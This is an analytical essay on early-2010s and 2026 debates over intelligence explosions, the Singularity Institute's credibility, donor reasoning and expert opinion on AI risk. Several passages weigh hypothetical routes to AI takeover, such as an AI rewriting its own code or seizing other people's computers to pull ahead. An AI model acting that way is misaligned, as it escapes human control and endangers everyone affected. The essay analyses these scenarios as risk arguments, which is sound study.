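Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, which surprised Yudkowsky because the idea had never occurred to him. He answered that different problems need different methods. Engineers who understand each part of a system precisely can plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch. People planning an ordinary project do better with the outside view, which means assuming that it will go about as well as similar projects have, because planners are too optimistic about their own case. But when the underlying causes change, people cannot agree on which past cases are similar. For such cases, he recommended a weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

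He applied this to Moore's Law, a trend produced by human engineers whose neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he was confident that progress would speed up, though he would not say by how much or whether the curve would still be exponential.

Yudkowsky's historical example was the first molecule that copied itself. For nine billion years, a star that burned longer or brighter did not pass on its advantage to other stars. Once a molecule began to make copies with occasional errors, better copiers became more common and gave rise to even better ones. Nobody could have foreseen this by extrapolating from the stars. But Yudkowsky didn't claim that he would have foreseen it, so the example shows only that the outside view can fail to predict a great change, which doesn't establish that the weak inside view can predict one. Past conflicts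 between the two methods would have shown which did better, but he had trouble thinking of any.

Hanson replied that he put the chance of the old pattern not continuing at between a quarter and a half, so a break would hardly have surprised him. He objected instead to Yudkowsky's reliance on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had tested on a wide range of events.

The argument from faster minds is convincing about speed, but it doesn't show that only one project will have such minds. If ten companies run them at the same time, progress speeds up just as much and no single company decides the future. Yudkowsky's case for a single winner required self-improvement to happen faster than information leaked. By his own account, his method was too rough to estimate these rates.

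### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was trying to build a general AI himself. The institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008. For a time he held the title of Director of Research at the institute, although he directed only OpenCog, and he was still an adviser when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the essay. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Several people had told him that continuing with OpenCog was therefore equivalent to killing everybody.

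Goertzel agreed that AI might wipe out humanity. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but had found no clear argument that this was likely. He therefore put together a four-step argument from conversations and scattered texts, and objected to each step.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
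2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel thought values were fairly robust, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which the machine rapidly improves itself and people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible, but very unlikely until a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be somewhat gradual.
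4. A hard takeoff will very probably be fatal unless it starts from a provably friendly machine. Goertzel had no firm view of the probability and expected experiments with early systems to show what it depended on.

On LessWrong, a defender of the institute objected that Goertzel had misstated the point about fragile values. The main worry, the defender said, was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put human values into a machine in the first place, and would settle for crude substitutes. This version of the argument is stronger, and Goertzel's appeal to history doesn't answer it. Human values have varied a great deal, but always among people with human brains, which a machine would not have.

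Another reader argued that if Goertzel expected his machine to have exactly the right goals before any takeoff, he was already working on Friendly AI and disagreed with the institute only about technique. A third could not understand how he could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything we value and still not be alarmed. Goertzel's answer, given in his essay, was that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

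Goertzel's distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than he suggested. If a hard takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and half of all such takeoffs would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 25 per cent. That is well short of "highly likely", but most people would still refuse to run the risk. Goertzel gave no figure for either probability. His objections are a much stronger argument against the institute's confidence than against its case for caution.

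Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. Any proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a mathematically exact goal. He thought one of his own designs, GOLEM, might permit such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. Hibbard had made a more abstract objection in 2005, citing the physicist Roger Penrose's argument, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a machine based on a consistent mathematical system must be less capable than a human. Most logicians reject that argument, but Goertzel's practical doubts do not depend on it.

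Goertzel proposed to build simple general AIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems behaved and develop a theory of their ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect it from dangerous technology. Believers in the Scary Idea would object that an early system might take off during the experiments. But even if a local takeoff is coming, if safety theory has to grow out of experiments, the people who build the systems are best placed to develop it. That would be awkward for the institute, because according to Goertzel its researchers were not trying to build any.

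The institute kept talking to Goertzel. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began by listing what the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

All these arguments for a local takeoff depend on machine intelligence growing very fast for some time. The philosopher David Thorstad attacked a strong version of that assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted that machines might approach human intelligence, but denied that anyone had given good reason to expect them to keep improving at an accelerating pace until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. By comparison,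 a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

Thorstad pointed out that fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's Law going only by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

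According to Riley Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad also argues that one component that is hard to improve can hold back all the others, and that better hardware brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

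Some of Harris's readers objected that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that the proceeds can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons to demand a strong argument from the other side, not as a decisive objection. The two points are compatible, since diminishing returns make accelerating growth harder, and AI's contribution to its own improvement may or may not be large enough to overcome them.

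Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the institute needed. A company would not need a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a human to gain a dangerous lead over everyone else. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do, within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

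### Measuring the feedback in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research, so economists could begin to estimate how much AI progress speeds up further progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn help to find better algorithms. It calls the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. This happens when a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms lets researchers find further improvements more than 1 per cent faster. Below that threshold, the growth rate falls as the easy ideas run out.

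To estimate the loop, they multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds one.

- The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models.
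- The extra research effort that comes from one more point of capability is the quantity nobody has measured well. For the product to exceed one, it must be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Their rough estimate of the productivity gain per point is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 is sixteen points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the time of that release, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

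Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. In a survey by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a doubling over sixteen points is only about 4 per cent per point. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold algorithmic progress a year, while the estimates they list run as high as tenfold. At tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would exceed it. The finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the margin is thin.

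The feedback also seems to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the need for computing power to test ideas could slow this loop. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. The loop could also slow because AI may improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, but slowly at choosing what to research.

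If experiments remain the bottleneck, a small group of theorists cannot get far ahead of companies that own the computers. That supports Hibbard's view of the competition. Politics has also mattered, as local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues share one of Yudkowsky's worries. They warn that during a self-sustaining acceleration, companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

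Such an acceleration could also happen across several laboratories at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses much the same test as Yudkowsky's chain reaction, whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, but allows for research becoming harder. It then applies the test to several laboratories that learn from one another. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the pair. Hanson expected the sharing of discoveries to stop one team from getting far ahead, and in Burtsev's model this sharing can set off an acceleration of the whole field.

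The pace also depends on how long each round takes. In Burtsev's model, if each improvement leads to 1.1 more and a new generation of AI takes six months, an initial gain needs at least three and a half years to double, however much effort the laboratories put in. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the related conclusion that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. As long as a company needs months to train and test a new model, its rivals have some time to copy what it has learned.

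If the acceleration were spread over many companies, a small group of theorists could still affect the outcome, but it would have to persuade competing companies and governments to adopt its ideas. Hibbard accused the institute of neglecting this political work.

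## Should a non-expert believe the institute? The dispute over speculative reasoning

Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard knew enough about economics or AI to test the institute's arguments themselves, but most of the people it asked for money did not. Alexander Kruel, a German LessWrong user who wrote as XiXiDu, raised this problem in his post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* in August 2010. He was a donor and could follow much of the reasoning on the forum, but he couldn't tell whether it was true or only consistent, like a good novel. The post drew more than 500 comments.

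### A castle in the air

XiXiDu complained that the institute's case consisted of estimates based on other estimates. Each seemed reasonable to someone who accepted the ones before it, but he could find no data underlying them. He wrote that in German he would call this "a castle in the air". He granted that superhuman AI was a valid speculation, but thought that people who built a whole movement on it needed to support it with evidence of some other kind.

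XiXiDu saw no sign that anyone outside the institute had examined its case. There was no peer review and no published calculation that a reader could check, yet people were giving considerable sums. He also asked why the people best placed to see the danger, including Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, seemed calm and were not using all their influence to warn the world.

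A donor called Rain answered frankly that the institute would very probably fail in every way, despite having personally covered more than 3 per cent of its operating costs that year. Rain had looked for anyone else trying to build a superhuman machine for the good of humanity, had found nobody, and promised to switch to a better option if one appeared. This position doesn't require believing that the institute is good at its work, but it does assume that the danger is real and urgent, which is what XiXiDu was asking about.

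### Chains and disjunctions

One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether each step in his reasoning was certain enough to make the conclusion nearly certain. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, multiplying those chances gives the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 3 per cent chance. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

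Yudkowsky denied that his case was a chain in which every step had to hold. He told XiXiDu that a sudden takeoff was the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough. A machine might pull far ahead by thinking faster, rewriting its own code, or seizing other people's computers. If three independent routes to disaster each had a 20 per cent chance of leading there, the overall chance of disaster would be about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). A reader could then think each route improbable and still have good reason to worry.

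The case for the institute includes three routes to disaster, any one of which is enough, but it also includes steps that must all hold, so their chances have to be multiplied. None of the routes is possible unless someone builds a machine of more than human ability. If that has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of disaster falls from 49 to 24 per cent. For a donation to help, work done in advance must also be able to reduce the danger, and the institute must be able to do that work. If each of these conditions has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that the danger is real and the institute can do something about it is about 1 per cent. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a good defence of the claim about the cause, but not of the claim about the organisation, which still depends on every step being true.

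Both calculations also assume independence. If all three routes depend on self-improvement being easy for machines, they may succeed or fail together, and the 49 per cent drops back towards 20. In a chain, the truth of earlier steps can make later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other four has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones are true, the whole chain has a 65 per cent chance. A sceptic can also make any argument look weak by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each, since ten steps at 80 per cent come to only 11 per cent.

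The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio later recommended starting with better-defined events that could lead, in sequence, to catastrophe, instead of trying to predict the catastrophe directly. Laying out the steps exposes the assumptions, so people who disagree can find which step they disagree about. XiXiDu was asking the institute for something similar.

### Yudkowsky's advice to a doubtful donor

While preparing for the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky answered the post point by point and left others to find the links. XiXiDu had written that he could not judge the claims and so thought it unreasonable to commit everything to one cause. Yudkowsky told him to discount the value of each option by the probability that the claims behind it were true, then give everything to the option that did the most good per dollar. Investors spread their money to protect themselves against loss, but a small donor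 who wants to do the most good has no such reason, because a charity that makes the best use of the first hundred dollars will almost always make the best use of the next hundred.

XiXiDu said he understood that someone with a hundred starving babies and food for ten should feed ten of them properly. But he wanted to know whether the babies were real, because if they were only puppets, he might as well eat the food himself. He was asking how a donor should arrive at the probability that Yudkowsky's rule takes as given.

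Yudkowsky suspected XiXiDu of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. But if they prefer it when red wins because they think red is less likely in the second urn, they should prefer the second urn when black wins, so no consistent set of probabilities fits their choices. Yudkowsky concluded that XiXiDu should combine his doubts into a single probability and act on it.

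With the urn, a person who knows nothing has as much reason to expect red as black, and so puts the chance of each at 50 per cent. No similar reasoning gives a probability for an intelligence explosion. A well-meaning beginner could have said one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the difference might change which charity they chose.

Yudkowsky also asked whether XiXiDu had better data, arguing that suspending judgment was not a realistic policy. He was right that a donor who keeps the money has also made a decision. XiXiDu replied, "Where are the formulas?" If someone announced that a particle collider had a 75 per cent chance of destroying the world, he would ask how they got the number and what unconnected experts thought, and he would not accept being asked for better data. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who quotes 75 per cent. But even a 1 per cent chance would be enough to keep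 the collider switched off, so a rough argument can justify caution without a figure, while showing that AI deserves a donor's money more than malaria does takes a much better estimate.

Yudkowsky's other defence was that his boldest claims were "antipredictions". An antiprediction sounds daring, but it is only a claim that some narrow outcome is unlikely. For example, there is no reason why a machine should think at exactly human speed, so it is safer to expect that it won't. He also argued that most possible minds are not friendly to people, so a machine will be unfriendly unless someone takes great care. He said his long arguments were mostly meant to correct the mistaken intuitions that made these simple points seem strange.

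The point about speed is convincing, but the point about friendliness depends on how the machine comes about. Rain compared it to matter thrown together at random, which is much more likely to form a useless lump than a laptop. That is true, but factories make laptops reliably because engineers know how to build them. Counting possible minds helps predict what builders will produce only if they don't know how to give a machine its goals. The real question was whether they would know how by the time they built one, which can't be settled by counting possible minds.

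### What could count as evidence

Some of XiXiDu's opponents thought he wanted an experiment. One asked who would be insane enough to test whether a machine destroys the world, and said evidence also includes sound reasoning from known physics. XiXiDu answered that he already knew the arguments and wanted support for them from people with no connection to the institute.

A user called Gwern came closest to giving him this. He asked whether XiXiDu would accept a chess program as evidence that machines can far surpass people. Garry Kasparov's peak rating was 2851, about 350 points above a typical new grandmaster. The program Rybka was rated 3265, another 414 points higher, and a player with that lead should score about 92 per cent of the points. Gwern also pointed to a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. The circuit needed parts that were not connected to the rest of it.

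XiXiDu said that this was much closer to what he wanted, but that chess is too different from the skills a machine would need to overpower humanity. Another user claimed that a human could still beat the best programs if the programs started a pawn down, and doubted that the handicap would ever reach two pawns. Gwern offered to turn this into a prediction with a date, so that it could be checked.

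A user called soreff argued that some problems have a ceiling. If attempts at a record are random draws from an unchanging distribution, a hundred attempts produce about five records on average, and ten thousand produce only about ten. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also be used on itself, but the gains soon run out. Gwern objected that a compiler has to preserve exactly what the original program does, which limits how much it can improve the program, whereas an AI could change its methods. A non-expert can check these examples, although none of them settles whether an intelligence explosion is likely. They show that people could argue about the institute's premises without first reading hundreds of essays.

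### Silent experts and the advice to "level up"

Yudkowsky explained the lack of peer review by saying that scientists gain no prestige from working through an outsider's very long arguments. If he was right, their silence is only weak evidence against the institute's case. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an expert who has studied the case would speak out 60 per cent of the time if it is sound and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. That expert's silence should lower a 50 per cent belief in the case to about 30 per cent. But if only one expert in ten has studied it, and the other nine would be silent anyway, a randomly chosen expert's silence should lower the belief only to about 49 per cent.

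By this reasoning, Hanson is the most damaging name on XiXiDu's list. Minsky may never have looked at the argument, but Hanson had debated it with Yudkowsky at length and still thought it very unlikely that a single AI would suddenly take over.

XiXiDu had also mentioned the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, and one commenter proposed Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as a better example. The commenter recalled that Norvig wanted another twenty years of general technological progress before anyone tried again to build a general AI. The commenter added that the institute would clearly lose if the matter were decided by authority. However, Norvig's reported view counts only against general AI arriving soon and doesn't address whether it would be safe.

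Yudkowsky preferred that people judge the reasoning themselves. He told XiXiDu that if he read enough, he would either find the reasoning better than any he had seen or understand the arguments well enough not to care who disagreed. He offered, as a sample, his essays on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch. XiXiDu had cited this interpretation as a conclusion too weakly supported to build on, and Yudkowsky promised that the essays would show how solid it was.

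This is an odd test for a beginner, because physicists disagree about many-worlds and a reader without training can tell only that the essays are persuasive. Even being right about quantum mechanics would be weak evidence of being right about AI. The graduate student who had written *Existential Risk and Public Relations* gave the example of Alexander Grothendieck, who was one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century but, in the student's view, had badly misguided ideas about how to save humanity. The student added that Yudkowsky had achieved far less than Grothendieck.

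In 2011 XiXiDu asked Baez, a highly regarded mathematician, whether he would read the material. Baez answered that he had read most of it, had been interested in AI and the possibility of a singularity since about 1980, and had interviewed Yudkowsky for that reason. XiXiDu saw only two explanations, that there was no strong case or that a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it in thirty years. But Baez might have accepted much of the case and still judged that he could do more about the environment. He had not given his own opinion in the interview, because he was the one asking the questions. His example shows that an able person could read the material and not change course, so people who were unconvinced had not necessarily failed to read it.

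In the same exchange, XiXiDu said the institute deserved to exist but did not need another $100,000 on top of its $500,000 a year. He also claimed it did not disclose how it spent its money, but another user corrected him by pointing to its tax filings.

Another LessWrong user told XiXiDu to "level up first". This user could not evaluate physics research, and so accepted not knowing which of it was correct rather than trying to judge it from physicists' quarrels. XiXiDu asked what a politician should do if he had no time to level up but had to decide now whether to fund an AI project or a particle accelerator. XiXiDu asked whether the politician should read the Sequences or trust a fringe group against all the experts.

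The advice is sensible for someone who only wants to know the truth and can wait, but it fails for the politician and for donors, who have to act before they understand. People in that position usually ask for an independent review. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had physicists assess the safety of its new collider before it began operating in 2008. In 2010 nobody could order an equivalent review of superhuman AI, because no established group of experts studied it. XiXiDu set out to ask the people with the most relevant expertise he could find.

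### Publications and letters to researchers

In the comments under his August post, XiXiDu had already told the institute's supporters that it would help to have a list of the main propositions, each with references to work by people outside the organisation. On 1 November 2010, days after Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea", he wrote a separate post on what he would like the institute to publish.

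The institute's literature became easier to examine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the institute, set out the case for an intelligence explosion in a chapter for an academic collection, and wrote only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series on strategy, recommends starting with three articles: that chapter, a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, and a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. Yudkowsky's paper already existed when XiXiDu complained, so supporters could have sent him to it before sending him to an archive of essays and a book-length debate.

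In December 2012 the University of Oxford hosted a conference on the risks of general AI. According to the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the papers later filled a special volume of an AI journal. Bostrom was one of the two academic organisers, so the conference was not neutral. But it ran jointly with the annual meeting of researchers trying to build general AI, and they were well placed to object.

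XiXiDu began writing to researchers in 2011, starting with Minsky, who never replied. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36people who answered. Most worked in AI, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. The table gives the answers of four computer scientists, which XiXiDu published together, followed by those of Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

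| Researcher | When AI will match people | Human extinction through badly made AI | More serious dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100, for about 80% of human jobs | 0.01% this century | Terrorists with nuclear weapons |
| David Plaisted | No date, but later than people think | No figure; he expected people to take precautions | Nuclear or biological weapons, perhaps a natural disaster |
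| Peter Bentley | No date | Extremely unlikely, and then only because people relied on a stupid machine | People's dependence on their gadgets |
| Hector Levesque | No idea | Low | Climate or microbiology, for example |
| Shane Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, within about a year of human-level AI | None; an engineered germ came a close second |

Most of these answers were reassuring, but they are hard to interpret. Nilsson gave a 90 per cent chance that a human-level machine would become far superior within five years. Combined with his dates, this implies about a 45 per cent chance of a vastly superior machine by 2055. His figure for extinction then implies a chance of less than 1 in 4,500 that such a machine would destroy humanity. Either he was extraordinarily confident that it would be safe, or he was picturing something tamer than the institute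 was. One LessWrong user suggested that he meant machines that do people's jobs, which would aim to fill orders for paperclips, not to turn the world into paperclips.

Several readers blamed the questions. They thought "human-level intelligence" made researchers think of robots from films, and the letters could make the institute's supporters look like cranks. XiXiDu answered in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the forum to refine the questions and changed them both times. The final version asked about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

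Other readers said that experts on narrow AI, such as programs for planning or recognising images, had no special authority on general AI. Legg did work on general AI and called it his number one risk for the century, but he had also won a $10,000 prize from the institute. Researchers who had never studied the argument were poorly placed to judge it, and most of those who had studied it did so because it appealed to them. A fair test would need capable people who had read the argument carefully without being drawn to it beforehand, and XiXiDu could not find many such people by writing letters.

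One forum reader found the experts' answers depressing, and another asked why, since experts who expect no disaster should make a disaster seem less likely. A third replied that experts who deny a real threat will do nothing to prevent it. Both effects are possible, but a person who treats expert alarm as evidence of danger cannot also treat expert calm as evidence of danger. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists a score of 88 points for Legg's interview and 22 for the one with Nilsson and his three colleagues. Readers may have preferred the expert who agreed with them, although Legg's later fame could also explain the gap.

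People kept arguing about what the experts thought. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended a review by the blogger Scott Alexander that covered only highly cited professors and respected scientists at large companies. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later surveyed his colleagues to refute Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, replied that he had not addressed the explanation that made the book influential. Yudkowsky had told XiXiDu much the same in 2010.

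### Should AI come before other dangers?

A donor who accepted that AI was dangerous still had to decide whether to fund work on it before work on nuclear war or engineered disease. On 17 August 2010, days after XiXiDu's post, the same graduate student raised this question in a post called "Other Existential Risks". The student understood the institute to claim that an organisation with its resources could best prevent a global catastrophe by working on AI, and asked for a numerical comparison with work on other dangers. As far as the student knew, the institute had never published one.

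Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI within one to ten decades, probably towards the early end. The student conceded that AI should take priority if this was right, but found no detailed argument for the forecast. Supporters also said that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from every other danger. The student answered that people first have to survive until it arrives, so the other dangers matter more the longer AI takes. If those dangers had a 0.2 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over fifty years and about 33 per cent over two hundred.

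Some supporters argued that AI was unusually neglected, but the student replied that the same was true of every existential risk. Others pointed out that a nuclear war or a resource shortage would probably leave survivors. The student objected that a disaster that permanently kept humanity from a much better future would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

A commenter answered with a calculation based on Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". By Bostrom's figures, reducing the chance of a 10,000-year setback to civilization by ten percentage points is only as valuable as reducing existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points.

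The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that humanity always recovers. The student replied that the worry was about permanent obstruction, and even a small chance of that changes the result. If one such disaster in a thousand left humanity permanently unable to rebuild, cutting the probability of the disaster by ten percentage points would also cut existential risk by 0.01 of a percentage point, which is worth a hundred times as much as the delay it avoids. The two benefits are equal when the chance of never recovering is one in 100,000, and nobody knew whether the true chance was higher or lower.

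The sum shows that a comparison between dangers depends mainly on how likely each is to do permanent damage, not that AI should come first. In 2010, estimates of that likelihood were no firmer for nuclear war than for AI. The student thought that people should learn more about all the dangers before concentrating on one, and that the institute could reasonably claim, though not with confidence, that AI was the best area to work on.

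## Do grand claims drive people away from the cause?

The same graduate student, who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, accused the institute of making AI and other dangers worse shortly before he asked it to compare them. He thought extinction was a serious risk and wanted many more people to work on preventing it. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he argued that Yudkowsky's remarks about his own importance put off people who might have helped. If so, those remarks could do harm even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger and his own importance.

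### The meteorite remark

His example came from video answers Yudkowsky recorded for LessWrong readers in January 2010. Yudkowsky said that if a meteorite killed him, Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, his main collaborator, would have to recognise another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up. Yudkowsky said he knew of no one else who could do that.

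The remark sounds less boastful in the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*. Yudkowsky was answering a reader's question about what would happen to Friendly AI research if he disappeared in a "freak meteorite accident". He began by saying that Herreshoff could not yet replace him but was young and might come to lead the work, which would be very nice. Multifoliaterose ended his quotation just before the words "or I'd be working with them". Yudkowsky was explaining that anyone able to do the work would already be on the project, and a person can be hard to replace in a field of two or three people without mattering much to the world.

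However, Yudkowsky made the larger claim in other answers in the same recording. He called the present "crunch time for the entire human species" and said that saving it came down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". He also imagined a future child asking an adult what they had done at the turning point of history. The adult says they made art to inspire people to fight global warming, and the child asks, "What's global warming?" Anyone who heard all of this would reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky thought hardly anyone alive was doing work as valuable as his. Multifoliaterose represented the recording as a whole fairly, though he was less fair to the answer he quoted.

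### From disbelief to dislike

Listeners had no way to check the claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost everyone else's, so multifoliaterose expected nearly all of them to disbelieve it. He thought their disbelief would spread to existential risk because Yudkowsky campaigned about it. He borrowed an analogy from the LessWrong writer Yvain, who had compared the brain to a forum where users vote comments up and down. Someone allergic to cats votes "cats" down a little. In the same way, a listener who finds Yudkowsky unbelievable votes down both him and existential risk.

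The reaction is stronger when a claim looks like a bid for status. Yvain had suggested that people believe conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks partly because it lets them feel they have found a deep secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. Multifoliaterose thought that his acquaintances put Yudkowsky's claims in the same category. People with no opinion of Yudkowsky would then avoid the subject so as not to be associated with it.

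He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by talking this way, and that donations to the institute probably did more harm than good. He attributed the problem to social naivety and did not accuse Yudkowsky of bad faith. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute that they would give if, and only if, it made its staff take great care to avoid claims that people would not believe. He recommended this even to donors who thought the institute did some good overall.

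This advice suits rich donors much better than poor ones. A threat to withhold money could have worked for a donor as large as Thiel, but not for a typical LessWrong reader. Suppose a donor withholds $1,000 until the staff change how they talk, and this has a one in fifty chance of working. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the change would do about fifty times as much good as the gift.

### What the mathematicians' reactions show

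Multifoliaterose's evidence came from people he had met while studying pure mathematics. Many were very able, and he wished they would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and multifoliaterose thought Yudkowsky's grander statements had lowered their opinion of his other claims. He gave no numbers and quoted none of these people.

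This is reasonable evidence that some capable people disliked what they heard. It is much weaker evidence that they became less willing to think about extinction, because he did not report what they thought before they heard of Yudkowsky. Some may have rejected the argument about AI itself and mentioned Yudkowsky's manner because it was easier to explain.

LessWrong's regulars were a sample biased in the opposite direction. One said he had become interested in the subject only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality impressed him enough that he was willing to listen to the stranger claims. Multifoliaterose replied that he knew some people had this experience but was talking about the average effect. Nobody can work out that average by looking only at people who walked away after hearing Yudkowsky, or only at those who stayed.

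The user who had warned that newcomers would suspect a cult thought multifoliaterose had, if anything, understated the problem. After Roko's post was deleted, he had wondered whether he wanted anyone to associate him with the site. But he also said Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had convinced him that technological risks deserved far more attention. The community embarrassed him, but he did not think less of the cause, so his case supported only part of multifoliaterose's theory.

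According to multifoliaterose, Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, accepted that it had done some damage to the reputation of existential risk but thought its overall effect was positive. Their disagreement depends on how many of the people put off by the institute would otherwise have helped, which neither of them knew. Suppose 1,000 people hear of the institute, ten start working on the problem as a result, and 300 are put off (these figures are invented). If one in a hundred of those 300 would otherwise have helped, the cause gains ten people and loses three, but if one in ten would have, it loses thirty.

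### Honesty and the choice of audience

One commenter asked what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor wanted to know whether the institute's work had a higher expected value than anyone else's, since he could hardly refuse to answer because he lacked the evidence to convince a typical smart person. Multifoliaterose replied that organisations often reveal some things only when asked. But this rule would have allowed the meteorite remark, since a reader had asked for it.

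His other answer was better. He believed that some politicians did more for humanity than all existential risk researchers combined, and also that existential risk was the cause with the most room for additional money. These beliefs are consistent because the total value of someone's work differs from the value of the next dollar spent on it. The institute could therefore ask for money without ranking its staff against the rest of humanity.

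Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, objected that people cannot choose how confident they are, and that appearing less confident than you are is equivalent to lying. A programmer pointed out that the public often takes confidence as a sign of status, not as an estimate of probability. His non-technical colleagues complained that he said "maybe" and "probably" too much, although "it'll probably work" accurately described how often his programs worked.

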